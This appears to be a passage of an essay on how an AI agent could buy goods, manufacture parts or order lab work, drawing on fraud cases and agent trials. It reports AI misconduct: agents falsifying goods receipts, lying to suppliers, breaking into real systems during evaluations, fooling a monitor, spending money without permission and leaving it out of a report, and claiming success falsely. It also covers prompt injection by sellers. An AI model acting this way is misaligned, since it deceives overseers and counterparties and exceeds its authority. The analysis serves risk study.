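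At the pump company, an order of that size would go to the purchasing manager, who would find a real customer order behind it. The manager would also have to check the stock to see that the purchase was unnecessary. However, the agent recorded its reasons in the log and listed the purchase in its final report, which suggests a mistake rather than dishonesty.

In another attempt, GLM-5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, scheduled production for a date before the parts could arrive, then recorded the parts as received. In a real company this would be a false goods receipt, and the three-way match depends on that record being true. The agent could do this because it had the access of both a buyer and a warehouse clerk, which separation of duties is meant to prevent.

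### What companies let agents do

Commercial purchasing agents generally have narrower jobs than Luna or Mona. In 2024, Microsoft announced a Supplier Communications Agent for Dynamics 365 that contacts suppliers about orders already placed, to confirm deliveries and prevent delays. SAP has announced an agent that compares suppliers' bids but leaves the buyer to award the contract.

Walmart has used a chatbot from the company Pactum to negotiate terms with suppliers of goods that it uses itself rather than resells. *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (Van Hoek, DeWitt and colleagues, Harvard Business Review, 2022) reports that in a Canadian pilot the chatbot reached agreement with 64% of 89 suppliers, against a target of 20%. One of the article's writers was a Walmart manager, so the assessment is hardly neutral. The chatbot could trade a discount against payment terms, for example,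 but only within limits that Walmart had set, and it did not determine what Walmart needed.

*Flowr* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that covers more of the process and was tried out with a large supermarket chain. Separate agents forecast demand, monitor stock, write purchase orders and deal with suppliers, but a supply chain manager must approve an order before the system confirms it with the supplier. Several models adapted from different base models answer each question, and another model compares their answers and makes a final decision. Their judgements should be more independent than those of Claudius and Seymour Cash, although models trained on the same company's records could still share errors.

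Each Flowr order also comes with a written justification for the choice of supplier. This helps the manager check the order, but the same system that submits the order for approval writes the justification. GPT-5.5, for example, could have written a fluent justification for its 19 unnecessary units.

### Limits and signed mandates

A company that delegates buying to an agent has to decide how much the agent may spend and how to enforce the limit. The weakest method is to put the limit in the agent's instructions, because the agent can forget an instruction or let someone talk it out of one. In phase one of Project Vend, the instructions gave the machine's capacity and added, "Do not make orders excessively larger than this" (quoted in Willison, *Project Vend*). A card limit or an approval limit in the ERP system still applies when instructions fail, provided the agent can't change the setting.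 But it restricts only the amount, so an agent with enough money on its card can still buy 3,000 gloves instead of bread.

A supplier can usually hold a company to an order that the company's AI agent placed. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' software can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the software's actions. The company may have a complaint against whoever sold it the agent, but it usually still has to pay the supplier.

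Google's Agent Payments Protocol, launched in September 2025, is an attempt to standardise how an agent proves its authority to buy. Its main document is the mandate, a record of what a user has authorised, digitally signed so that later tampering can be detected. Suppose a buyer at the pump company asks an agent to find seals. If the buyer is present when the agent finds an offer, they sign a cart mandate, which lists the exact goods and price. If the buyer will be away, they can sign an intent mandate in advance, which might allow the agent to buy up to 400 seals at no more than $6.50 each before Friday. A separate payment mandate informs the bank or card network that an AI agent was involved and whether the user was present.

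Signatures would deal with some of the failures described above. The journalists' forged board notes would not have worked against payment software that required a valid signature from an authorized person. In a dispute, the buyer, seller and bank could all check the same record.

A mandate can't establish that anyone wanted the goods. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can't Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* that in November 2026 an investor named Matt Smith received 72 eggs he had not asked for. Smith had given his personal agent a photo of a shopping list. The agent put four cartons of 18 eggs in the cart, and by its account Smith himself checked out. It first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs, until Smith pointed out that the list had no such line. In a sense the purchase was properly authorised, and a cart mandate would have recorded it that way.

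The same applies to the pump company's corrupted bill of materials. A manager's signature on the order for 850 housings would be genuine even if the order didn't reflect a real need. An intent mandate leaves another gap because the agent can choose any purchase that fits the mandate's wording. A mandate for 400 seals leaves the agent little choice, but one for "workshop supplies up to $5,000 a month" would allow many purchases that nobody intended. Companies will be tempted to write such broad mandates because frequent approval requests defeat the purpose of having an agent.

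### Mistakes, manipulation and hidden goals

Most of the odd purchases in these trials look like mistakes. No one has identified any purpose, including any of the agents' own, for buying the gloves, the toilet seat covers, the eggs or the 19 unnecessary units. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful caused many of its shop's problems, because it led Claudius to do business like a friend who wants to be nice.

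Customers have also manipulated buying agents into real purchases, as the PlayStation shows, but evidence about manipulation by sellers comes mainly from simulations. In the second version of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, an agent starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. Some suppliers overcharge it or try to deliver something other than what they offered. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft had simulated businesses compete to sell to AI agents. Some sellers planted instructions in their messages, and some models, including GPT-4o, which was already old by then, sent all their payments to the manipulators, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. Sellers will presumably try such tricks on real agents once enough of those agents have money to spend.

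Buying agents have deceived sellers too. Andon Labs reported in early 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, repeatedly promised suppliers exclusive business it did not intend to give them, in order to get lower prices. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* reports that later that year GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 without deception in a version with several competing agents, and that misconduct did not improve the Opus models' results. These lies served the agents' assigned goal of making money, so they are not evidence of a hidden goal. They matter for the ordering claim because a supplier who asks a buyer about end use relies on an honest answer.

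Nobody has caught an agent in these trials buying something for a concealed purpose of its own, though Anthropic's report on phase one says that more capable AIs may in the longer term have reason to acquire resources without human oversight. The absence of cases is reassuring only to the extent that someone could have spotted one. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that the company can check almost every customer interaction by hand because it has few machines, but cannot read everything its agents write, so it uses other AI agents to look for clear cases of misalignment.

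A surplus of ordinary goods is unlikely to show clearly whether an agent over-ordered on purpose. Smith's agent could find no note explaining why it had chosen four cartons, and an agent concealing its reason would give much the same answer. While agents make so many innocent mistakes, investigators would struggle to identify a small deliberate one from the purchase alone and would have to look at where the goods went.

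## Orders placed by impostors, intruders and insiders

The AI agents that ran the shops and the café had permission to buy things. A misaligned AI might not have permission. Cases of human fraud give some idea of whether suppliers would deliver anyway. People have obtained millions of dollars' worth of goods by posing as another organisation's buyer or by misusing their own purchasing jobs. Breaking into a company's software could also work, but there is much less evidence of anyone getting goods that way.

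### Goods bought on credit

The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities*, a public warning from 2023, describes criminals who email suppliers in the name of a real US company and order goods in bulk. Suppliers often give the supposed customer the usual 30 or 60 days to pay, and the criminals use this time to order more. The supplier discovers the fraud when it tries to collect payment or contacts the real company. The criminals have taken construction materials, agricultural supplies, computer hardware and solar energy products.

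*Criminal Actors Use Business Email Compromise to Steal Large Shipments* (2022), a joint advisory from the FBI, the US food regulator (FDA) and the agriculture department (USDA), gives examples from the food trade. In February 2022, a manufacturer filled orders from four fake customers for milk powder worth almost $600,000, and realized something was wrong only when no payment arrived. In April, another supplier ran a credit check before releasing a first load worth more than $100,000. The company it checked was real and had good credit, but had not placed the order. The supplier limited its loss by refusing to release a second load before being paid.

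A sugar supplier caught an impostor that August. It received a request, containing grammatical errors, to buy a truckload of sugar on credit. The request supposedly came from a senior officer of a company outside the food business. The supplier contacted that company directly and found that nobody by that name worked there.

Suppliers shipped something in four of the advisory's five examples. The examples don't show how often such orders succeed, because the agencies chose them as warnings and a supplier that turns down a dubious order has little reason to report it.

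Thieves also commit this fraud by posing as government customers. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Fake Government Procurement Schemes* (2024) describes foreign criminals who send businesses forged requests for quotations, mostly for phones, laptops and other electronics. When a business quotes a price, they accept it and send a forged purchase order with an agency's logo and the usual contract terms. They also deceive commercial warehouses into receiving the goods for export. *NET RFQ* (2025), a study by the email security company Proofpoint, found that such schemes were still widespread and relied on forwarding services, warehouses and individuals. A thief who never touches the goods can therefore find people to receive them, some of whom don't know they are aiding a theft.

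Suppliers shipped because they wanted the sale and the orders looked routine, with a familiar name and ordinary paperwork. The GSA Office of Inspector General, which investigates fraud involving the US government's central purchasing agency, lists warning signs that include misspellings, awkward sentences, urgency, and delivery addresses unconnected to the supposed buyer. Some of these signs will become less useful because an AI agent can easily write a letter without spelling mistakes, though it still has to give a delivery address.

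Harvard University's *Fraudulent Activity by Persons Impersonating Harvard Affiliates* (2025) links AI to a rising risk of this kind of fraud. Some suppliers had already lost money on false Harvard orders, while others had asked their contacts at the university whether an order was real. This check works however well the order is written, provided the supplier doesn't use the contact details given in it.

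### The Navy officer who did not exist

At least one group of impostors has obtained sensitive goods. From October 2015 to March 2017, a ring of thieves posed as US Navy contracting staff, including a fictitious officer called Daniel Drunz. According to *California Fraudster Sentenced to Four Years in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Maryland, three companies shipped goods to them without prior payment. The ring obtained about 2,109 televisions in all, as well as phones, computers and specialised communications equipment.

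One of the three, a defence contractor, supplied $3.2 million worth of equipment for intercepting communications on a false purchase order sent in August 2016, according to court documents reported by Quartz. Exporting this equipment requires a licence. The delivery address was supposed to be a Navy installation but was an ordinary office in Chantilly, Virginia, and the equipment then went on to Los Angeles.

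The contractor's staff knew what the equipment did and presumably knew it was sensitive, but they were wrong about the end user. So a supplier's knowledge of its own product doesn't protect it when an impostor poses as a plausible buyer, such as the Navy ordering communications equipment.

Quartz put the ring's total takings at $10.6 million and Navy Times (2020) put them at $7.7 million, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Virginia Woman Sentenced to 54 Months in Federal Prison* (2022) gives losses of more than $4.4 million. A consultant on federal contracting told Quartz that ordinary attempts of this kind might cost a supplier $20,000 to $30,000, and that he had never seen one reach this level.

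The ring was also careless with its premises and deliveries. A member had rented the Chantilly office under a stolen identity, and investigators made their breakthrough by tracing the rental. In early 2017, FedEx held back a suspicious delivery of 188 televisions addressed to another member. She and her brother went to a FedEx facility, where she demanded the televisions for "hospital services" but did not get them. The carrier in the pump example knew almost nothing about the goods, but a carrier needs little information to question a delivery of 188 televisions to one person.

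### Eight years of orders at Yale

Jamie Petrone, the finance and administration director of the emergency medicine department at Yale's medical school, could approve purchases below $10,000 herself, so she didn't need to impersonate anyone. According to *Former Yale Med School Employee Pleads Guilty*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Connecticut, from at least 2013 she ordered electronics with the school's money, or had her staff order them, and shipped them to an out-of-state business that resold them and paid her. She split the purchases into orders below her limit and said the equipment was for particular medical studies and other needs. Yale lost about $40,504,200.

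If every order was below $10,000, there must have been more than 4,050 of them, or nine or ten a week for about eight years. Her approval limit applied only to the size of each order, and evidently nothing effective restricted how many could be placed. Yale Daily News' *Former School of Medicine administrator sentenced to nine years in prison* reports that the thefts grew, with almost $25.5 million of the total falling in the fiscal years 2019 to 2022. Petrone estimated that about 90% of her computer-related purchases were fraudulent, so the department's computer spending might have looked surprisingly high to anyone who compared it with the number of staff.

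The suppliers had no reason to complain, because their orders really came from Yale, which paid for them. A three-way match probably wouldn't have helped Yale, because the suppliers delivered the equipment it was paying for.

According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *A former Yale employee admits she stole $40 million in electronics* (2022), the volume of Petrone's orders attracted attention in June 2020, but she said her department was updating its equipment. The scheme continued until August 2021, when an anonymous tipster told Yale officials that she was placing suspiciously large orders and putting some of the packages in her own car. Auditors reviewed her orders and emails that month, and she had been arrested by 3 September.

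An AI agent with the same authority could place 4,050 small orders much faster and write a different plausible reason for each, but it would have more difficulty physically moving the packages after delivery. An employer could limit the agent's total monthly spending as well as the size of each order. A monthly limit would have made a large difference at Yale.

### Break-ins to business software

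An intruder with stolen access to a company's ERP system could place orders without forging a letter or working at the company, and in 2025 many intruders may have had such access. SecurityWeek's *SAP Zero-Day Targeted Since January, Many Sectors Impacted* reported that attackers had compromised hundreds of SAP systems. The *Executive Threat Overview* from Onapsis, a company that secures such software, says the affected component supports SAP's ERP, supply-chain and supplier-management products, among others. ERP News' *One Year After CVE-2025-31324* noted that a report had named the SAP flaw among the three that attackers exploited most often in 2025. Another of the three affected Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies also use for purchasing and accounts.

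Onapsis warns that this kind of access bypasses separation of duties and could allow an intruder to change financial records or make fraudulent payments. The company sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in stressing the risks. The reports describe compromised systems, but they do not describe anyone ordering goods through them.

Onapsis also says that an intrusion may leave no trace in SAP's standard audit logs, so some false orders could have gone unnoticed. But ordering goods with stolen access is conspicuous, since the paperwork and the delivery normally reach the company's own staff. Criminals can make money from stolen data or ransom demands without arranging a delivery, which may be why data theft and ransom demands are more familiar results of a break-in.

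### AI models in other companies' systems

In 2026, AI models also entered companies' systems without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find secret information on another machine. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected, and they attacked real organisations.

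The model Claude Opus 4.7 obtained login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published malware that ran on 15 outside systems, then used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real. A fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, happened in January, but Anthropic did not identify it until August.

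Anthropic reports no order for goods in any of these incidents. Mythos 5 came closest to a purchase when it needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways of finding money to pay for the number and failed, then found a free email service that didn't require one. It could therefore continue its plan without the purchase, much as Yudkowsky's remark about blocked paths would suggest. But a free substitute is harder to find for a server or a machine tool than for an email account.

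Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing when Anthropic contacted them in late July, although the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. A supplier that has given credit will eventually check whether it has been paid, but a company whose data has been copied has no due date to prompt it to check.

Anthropic considers the models' behaviour reckless but found no sign that they were pursuing goals beyond the exercise or trying to evade oversight. The incidents are therefore better evidence about access than about motive. They show that a persuasive explanation can mislead software as well as people. When Anthropic later tested one type of monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's reasoning misled the monitor into treating everything as simulated. Petrone's explanation about new computers misled Yale in a similar way.

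*OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports another case, in which an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. This was not an order for goods either, but the omission matters for any company that relies on an agent's account of what it has bought. GPT-5.5, by contrast, listed its 19 unnecessary units in its final report. To find spending that an agent leaves out, the company has to compare the agent's report with the wallet or bank statement.

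### Thieves and customers

These frauds are weak evidence about whether an impostor could get parts made to order. Nearly all the thieves wanted money, so they chose goods they could resell, such as televisions, tablets and milk powder, which a supplier can send from stock after a few emails. A housing cast for one company's pump has almost no resale value. To order one, an impostor would also have to provide a drawing, answer the foundry's questions and perhaps approve a sample, and each exchange would give the foundry another chance to notice something odd.

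Thieves also have to keep finding new suppliers, because each one discovers the fraud once the payment date passes. For an AI that needed only one delivery, the 30 or 60 days before payment was due might be enough. But an AI that wanted parts from the same machine shop for a year would have good reason to pay on time and be a pleasant customer. It would then avoid what most often exposed the impostors, but it would need a source of money and a bank account, and its payments would leave records.

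The U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man Sentenced to More Than Three Years in Prison* describes a fraud that came closer to this. From July 2016 to May 2023, Pen Yu ordered biochemicals from the supplier MilliporeSigma while falsely claiming to belong to a biology laboratory at a Florida university. This got him more than $4.9 million in discounts and other benefits, such as free overnight shipping. He sent the products to China with false export documents. Because the fraud was in the discounts, MilliporeSigma was presumably still receiving some payment and had no large unpaid bill to raise suspicion. The scheme continued until the company's compliance staff noticed certain orders.

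Yu's scheme and Petrone's both lasted years longer than the false Navy officer's. Payment probably helped, but so did insiders, and two cases are too few to separate the effects. Known cases may also understate how long a paying buyer can last, because press releases cover only buyers who were caught.

Yu had two helpers. He gave a MilliporeSigma salesperson thousands of dollars in gift cards for arranging the discounted orders, and an employee in the university's stockroom diverted the products to him when they arrived. An AI using the same route would have needed both helpers and someone to do Yu's repackaging.

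## Contract and on-demand manufacturing

The people who posed as Navy or company buyers mostly took goods that suppliers already had in stock. An AI that needed something nobody sells would have to send a design to a contract manufacturer. For small orders of simple parts, on-demand manufacturers have automated most of the steps between the design file and the finished part. Larger and more unusual orders still involve a lot of discussion with the manufacturer.

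### From a design file to a part

Suppose the pump company needs 20 aluminium brackets. An engineer draws the bracket in a computer-aided design (CAD) program and uploads the 3D model to a manufacturer such as Proto Labs. According to the company's 2025 annual report (*Form 10-K*), software analyses the shape, checks whether the machines can make it (a cutting tool may not be able to reach the bottom of a deep, narrow slot, for example) and calculates a price. The engineer gets a link to the quotation, can change the order's details, and sees the new price immediately.

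The engineer also has to choose a tolerance, which is how far a dimension may differ from the stated size. A 10 mm hole that may be 0.1 mm too wide is cheap to make. If it may be only 0.01 mm too wide, the workshop has to cut more slowly and measure more carefully, which raises the price. Software can price either tolerance, but it usually can't determine which one the bracket needs.

Protolabs then makes the brackets in its own factory, or its software passes the job to a suitable partner workshop within minutes. A milling machine cuts each bracket from a block of metal, or a 3D printer builds it up in layers. Inspectors may use a 3D scanner or a coordinate measuring machine to compare the finished part with the design. Protolabs says it often dispatches parts within ten days of upload. The company serves more than 48,000 customers a year, nearly all of its business being online.

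Xometry runs a marketplace that matches buyers with independent workshops. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025 lists 81,821 active buyers and 4,996 active suppliers. Xometry's software prices most simple parts instantly, but its engineers review the quote if the file contains an assembly of several parts, if the buyer wants an unusual material or finish, or if one line of the order exceeds €7,000 or 1,000 pieces. The software also cannot price some shapes, such as a machined part with a sealed hollow inside. At Fictiv, another on-demand manufacturer, certain notes on a drawing prevent an instant quote, and staff typically take about an hour to review the drawing. Workshops that buy quoting software can set such limits themselves. DigiFabster's *Manual Review Thresholds (TBD Mode)* describes rules based on the order's total or the part's complexity.

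These reviewers mainly want to know whether they can make the part and what to charge for it. Xometry says it reviews large orders to offer the best price. Checks on customers and prohibited items are separate. In the UK, however, only corporate accounts can get a review, according to Xometry's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Private individuals can't request custom features and have to pay in advance.

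After the buyer has ordered, Xometry may put the order on hold while its engineers email to ask about a conflict between the model, the drawing and the quote. For example, the model might show a plain hole where the drawing specifies a screw thread. An AI agent could answer such an email in seconds if it knew what the hole was for.

The range of parts that software can price is growing. Xometry's European help page lists injection moulding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a metal mould, as requiring a manual quote, but the company added automatic quotes for it in late 2025.

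### From a design file to a circuit board

A circuit board maker needs a set of Gerber files, which describe each layer of the board. According to *Custom Boards*, Duke University's guide for beginners, the buyer only has to drop the folder of files onto the website of JLCPCB, a Chinese manufacturer, and look at a preview, leaving most of the settings alone. At PCBWay, a competitor, the price updates as the buyer changes the options, according to Silicon Chip's *How to Design PCBs, Part 3* (2026).

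To have the factory solder on the components as well, the buyer adds a bill of materials and a file that gives each component's position and rotation. The factory spreads solder paste on the board through a stencil, a machine places the components, and an oven melts the solder. The factory then uses cameras to check for missing or crooked parts. For some designs, according to Silicon Chip, the buyer receives a product that needs little more than a case.

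More can go wrong with a circuit board than with a bracket. A component may be out of stock, or the placement file may give it the wrong orientation. The factory can spot some of these problems and ask about them. But it can't easily tell whether a correctly built board works as intended unless the buyer supplies a test and explains what counts as a pass.

Some factories are also automating production. *This American factory claims to beat Chinese PCB suppliers on speed* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a CircuitHub plant in the US that builds 100 custom circuit board designs at once. The company claims to deliver five days faster than suppliers in Shenzhen, at a higher price.

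### Fifty air-quality sensors

Suppose a school wants 50 sensors that measure carbon dioxide and fine dust, one for each classroom. Each has a bought-in sensor module, a circuit board with a Wi-Fi chip, and a plastic case with air vents.

A hobby project gives some idea of the cost of a first trial. Svensson (2026), in *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, describes ordering the parts for a music synthesiser module from four sellers and the boards from JLCPCB. The minimum order was five boards, they arrived in about a week, and the whole project cost about $200. The school could expect to pay something similar for a trial sensor. The prices for the full batch below are rough guesses:

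| Item | Seller | What the buyer sends | Likely question | Cost for 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembled boards | Circuit board maker | Gerber files, bill of materials, placement file | Can we replace a capacitor that is out of stock? | $1,000 |
| Sensor modules | Electronics distributor | Part number | None | $1,250 |
| Printed cases | On-demand manufacturer | 3D models of both halves | Did you mean this wall to be so thin? | $800 |
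| Power supplies, cables, screws | Electronics distributor | Part numbers | None | $300 |

With $200 for the trial and perhaps $250 for shipping and duties, the total is $3,800, or $76 per sensor. The trial boards take a week to arrive and another week to test. If the full batch takes three weeks, the school has everything in a little over a month.

Perhaps ten people are involved, and none of them has to see the whole sensor. At the board maker, an engineer will probably look at the files, followed by a machine operator, an inspector and a packer. At the company that prints the cases, the first person to see the design may be the operator who takes the cases out of the machine. At the distributor, a warehouse worker picks boxes off a shelf.

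Someone still has to plug in the modules, load the software and close the cases, which takes more than eight hours at ten minutes per sensor. A contract manufacturer could do this work, but the job would then include assembly, which according to Xometry usually requires a manual review. The school can therefore order all the parts with very little discussion, but ordering finished sensors would take more.

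### Fifty thousand air-quality sensors

A larger order changes the process. Printing a case costs $16 in this example. Suppose a mould costs $6,000 and each moulded case costs $2. Moulding becomes cheaper once the number of cases exceeds:

cost of mould ÷ (cost per printed case − cost per moulded case) = 6,000 ÷ (16 − 2) ≈ 429

Printing 50 cases costs $800 and moulding them costs $6,100, but for 50,000 cases printing costs $800,000 and moulding $106,000. A buyer who wants 50,000 will almost certainly pay for the mould, which adds several steps that the school could skip.

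First, the manufacturer's engineers study the design and send back queries, such as whether they can thicken a wall, move a screw or loosen a tolerance that would be expensive to hold. The two companies then agree on a price, a minimum quantity and who owns the mould. A toolmaker needs weeks to cut the mould, so buyers in a hurry sometimes get their first parts from Proto Labs while they wait.

The first samples from a new mould often need correcting, because plastic shrinks and warps as it cools. The toolmaker can cut away more steel fairly easily, but adding it back is much harder, so engineers tend to leave extra steel in the mould at first. Once the samples look right, the factory does a first-article inspection, measuring an early part against every dimension on the drawing and sending the results to the buyer for approval. A small pilot run usually follows, to find out what goes wrong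 when workers assemble the product at normal speed.

All this can take months, and the manufacturer's staff learn far more about the product than the people who handled the school's order. They also expect the buyer to have engineers who can explain it. An AI agent could do this by email, but it would have to get many small details right, and a manufacturer investing in a new customer may well want to meet someone.

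### What AI can do for the buyer

In September 2026, OpenAI was advertising that its model GPT-6 Astra could turn a circuit diagram into a complete board layout. In *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?*, Posch (2026) wondered whether this worked only in controlled conditions. Since then, people have had several AI-designed devices made, and the devices worked.

Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) presents a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet, all of which worked without circuit fixes. The models Anthropic tried a little over a year earlier couldn't reliably lay out a circuit board. Diode Computers, a board manufacturer that had worked with Anthropic since those first tests, built the prototypes, according to EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026). An unfamiliar supplier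 might have been less accommodating.

OpenAI ran a similar test, announced in *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026) that two employees used Astra to design a device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model designed the case, circuit board and software in less than a week, and the aim was for nobody to edit the design directly. A contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

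However, the device would need several more rounds of review and changes before mass production. Astra did not always allow for the limits of the manufacturer's equipment, the tolerances or the details that assembly requires. A factory could make a few units of its design, but designing for mass production is harder. Newer models may already be better at this. On BenchCAD 2.0, a test of rebuilding 3D parts and tracing the connections on circuit boards, Astra scored 0.594 and a later internal OpenAI model scored 0.875.

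Svensson's synthesiser module is a more independent test, because Svensson is a customer with no special arrangement with the manufacturer. Claude Fable 5.2 spent about 30 minutes on the design, including the software, and chose all the components. Svensson measured the components when they arrived, because their documentation was incomplete, and the board needed a small revision. Svensson then uploaded the files to JLCPCB and soldered the parts on, following Claude's instructions. The synthesiser worked, although its knobs are too close together for comfortable use. A ready-made computer module performs most of its functions, so the design was not especially hard.

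An AI with no helper would have had trouble measuring the parts. It could have paid someone to measure them, or ordered the boards without measurements and found the mistake a week later.

More specialised software can lay out larger boards. Nijhawan (2026) reports that one engineer used a program from the company Quilter to lay out a two-board Linux computer with 843 components in less than a week, and that the computer started up on the first attempt. Quilter's *Project Speedrun* puts the engineer's work at 38.5 hours, compared with 428 hours quoted for manual layout. Quilter sells the program, and nobody tested the 428-hour estimate. The program also started from a circuit diagram that a person had already finished.

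An AI agent can also connect directly to a manufacturer. The software directory Glama lists a connector that lets an agent get prices from the circuit-board manufacturer JLCPCB, track orders and place paid ones. Ordering is off until the user enables it. Glama's *kicad-jlcpcb* describes a plug-in that turns a plain-language request, such as one for a soil-moisture sensor, into a board file with all the connections in place. Another program then routes the copper tracks, and the user can order the board in two clicks. Pipedream, an automation service, publishes sample code for checking a JLCPCB order alongside its connection to Claude.

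Xometry connects to buyers' ERP systems and to the CAD programs in which engineers draw parts. An agent at a pump company could therefore design a bracket, get a price and raise a requisition without using email. The company's approval limits would still apply to the order.

An agent could probably now do nearly all the buyer's work in getting 50 air-quality sensors made, except testing the trial unit and assembling the final units. Thousands of hobbyists and small firms already order this way, so an AI's order would be hard to distinguish from theirs.

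### Limits on scale and novelty

Few new designs work as well the first time as Svensson's did. According to I-Connect007, a trade publication, circuit board projects typically allow for as many as three to five respins, or corrected versions. If each takes a week to arrive and another week to test and redesign, five of them add ten weeks. An AI might cut the redesign to half an hour, but it would still have to wait for the boards and for someone to test them. It could save time by ordering several versions at once, but that would cost more and require more deliveries.

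Complicated products also have a lower yield, which is the share of finished units that work. Suppose each component has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being faulty or badly soldered. Then 0.999⁶⁰ = 94% of sensor boards with 60 components would work, or about 47 of the school's 50. Only 43% of computers with 843 components would work. Established factories have fault rates much lower than 1 in 1,000, which they achieve by building the same thing many times and tracking down each fault. A remote buyer with a new product has to pay for that learning, and somebody has to examine the failures.

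Mass production usually also needs machines made for one product. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on AI and manufacturing, explains why using the example of a product that takes 1,000 separate motions to make. A chain of 1,000 simple devices, each making one motion, can replace 1,000 general-purpose robots. If each device costs a hundredth as much as a robot and works ten times as fast, the chain produces 1,000 times as much for the same money. But somebody has to design and build the devices first, and this is often the costly bottleneck.

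The essay expects AI to ease the bottleneck by designing the machines, provided it uses only parts that existing tools can make. Computer-controlled cutting machines and 3D printers could then make the parts with little labour. If so, an AI could in principle order a production line piece by piece from on-demand manufacturers. But it would need thousands of successful orders, and a crew to assemble the line and get it running. That is a far bigger job than closing 50 plastic cases, and it would be hard to keep the crew from noticing that they are building a factory.

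Capacity is scarce too. CircuitHub says demand is already well ahead of what it can build. Proto Labs accepts orders for anything from one part to more than a million, but it has deliberately avoided routine high-volume work, where profit margins are low. A buyer who suddenly wants a large share of a factory's output has to outbid its regular customers or wait behind them.

Computer chips combine most of these problems. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) tested whether AI agents could design an analog-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number, for a manufacturing process whose details are public. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, given an older design as a reference, finished in 18.9 hours without human help. Its circuit passed the layout checks and met the specification in simulation. Another agent, given only the specification, missed the deadline despite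 advice from a person and help from a stronger model.

The agents sometimes reported success when they had failed. In one case, a quirk of the software gave a signal quality of about 67 decibels when the true figure was below 58 and the minimum was 60. A separate supervising agent helped catch the error by repeating the measurements. If such a mistake were found only after a foundry had made the chips, it would cost far more to fix than a mistake on a circuit board. Yoshioka did not have the chips made, and the simulations left out electrical noise and the small differences between transistors meant to be identical.

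Commercial foundries also disclose the details of their processes only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and Yoshioka notes that these customers can't pass the details to an AI model in the cloud. Yoshioka therefore tried open-weight models on a university's own servers with a commercial process. Kimi K3 passed five of six tasks and MiniMax M3 passed two, but neither could trace a fault from its symptoms. To have chips of its own design made, an AI would therefore need a company that a foundry was willing to trust with these details, while buying existing chips is much simpler.

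## Cloud laboratories and DNA synthesis orders

A DNA synthesis company makes DNA from a text file of genetic letters and sends it to the customer by courier. A cloud laboratory runs an experiment from a file of instructions and sends back the results. In Yudkowsky's 2008 story, the AI needs a person to mix the vials. Commercial cloud laboratories came later, and if one of them would do the mixing, the AI might not need that person.

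### From a protocol to data

Suppose a dairy company wants to know how acidity affects lactase, the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar. Its scientist plans to test every combination of eight acidity levels and four enzyme amounts three times. That makes 8 × 4 × 3 = 96 small reactions, which fit on one 96-well plastic plate.

The scientist writes a protocol (step-by-step instructions for the experiment) in a web browser, giving the volume of each liquid, the temperature, the waiting time and the measurement to take at the end. The laboratory's software checks that the instruments and chemicals are available and schedules the work. A robot then measures the liquids into the wells. A conveyor or robot arm takes the plate to an incubator and then to an instrument that measures the colour change in each well. The scientist receives the 96 measurements and a record of what the machines did.

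*What are Cloud Labs?* (Ireland, 2022) describes cloud laboratories with instruments worth millions of dollars, magnetic conveyor belts, and software that links the equipment to the chemical stock. The Guardian reported a similar setup at Strateos, where robot arms loaded samples into groups of instruments called work cells.

People in the building still have to unpack the lactase when it arrives, put it where the robots can reach it, refill the chemicals, and free jammed plates. The laboratory can accept only experiments that its equipment can run and its safety rules allow. If a step needs an unusual instrument or an experienced person's visual judgment, the customer has to do it elsewhere.

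One alternative is a contract research organisation, a company that does experiments for clients. These companies still rely heavily on skilled human labour, as Freethink's *Cloud labs are the “ghost kitchens” of science* points out. A scientist there would probably discuss the lactase experiment with the dairy company, suggest improvements and fill in details missing from the plan. A cloud laboratory does much less of this, so the customer has to specify everything, but can then repeat the experiment exactly by copying the file.

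For an AI, ordering from a cloud laboratory is much like getting a price from a workshop's web page instead of its sales clerk. Fewer people ask what the work is for, but fewer people correct mistakes. This matters little if the AI agent writes good protocols, but an agent that leaves out a step would get 96 useless measurements.

There are few cloud laboratories. *No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* argues that much larger counts include other kinds of automated laboratory, and RAND's survey of the field covered only 15. An AI could not make a hundred independent attempts, as it might with machine shops. After a few refusals, it would have contacted a large part of the industry.

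### Experiments run by AI models

In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University described Coscientist, a system built on OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked it to carry out a well-known type of chemical reaction using materials they supplied. Coscientist looked up the reaction online, chose suitable ingredients, and wrote the code for a robot that measures liquids. When its code for a heating device failed, it read the manual and corrected the mistake. The reactions worked, and although people carried the plates between machines, they left the decisions to the software.

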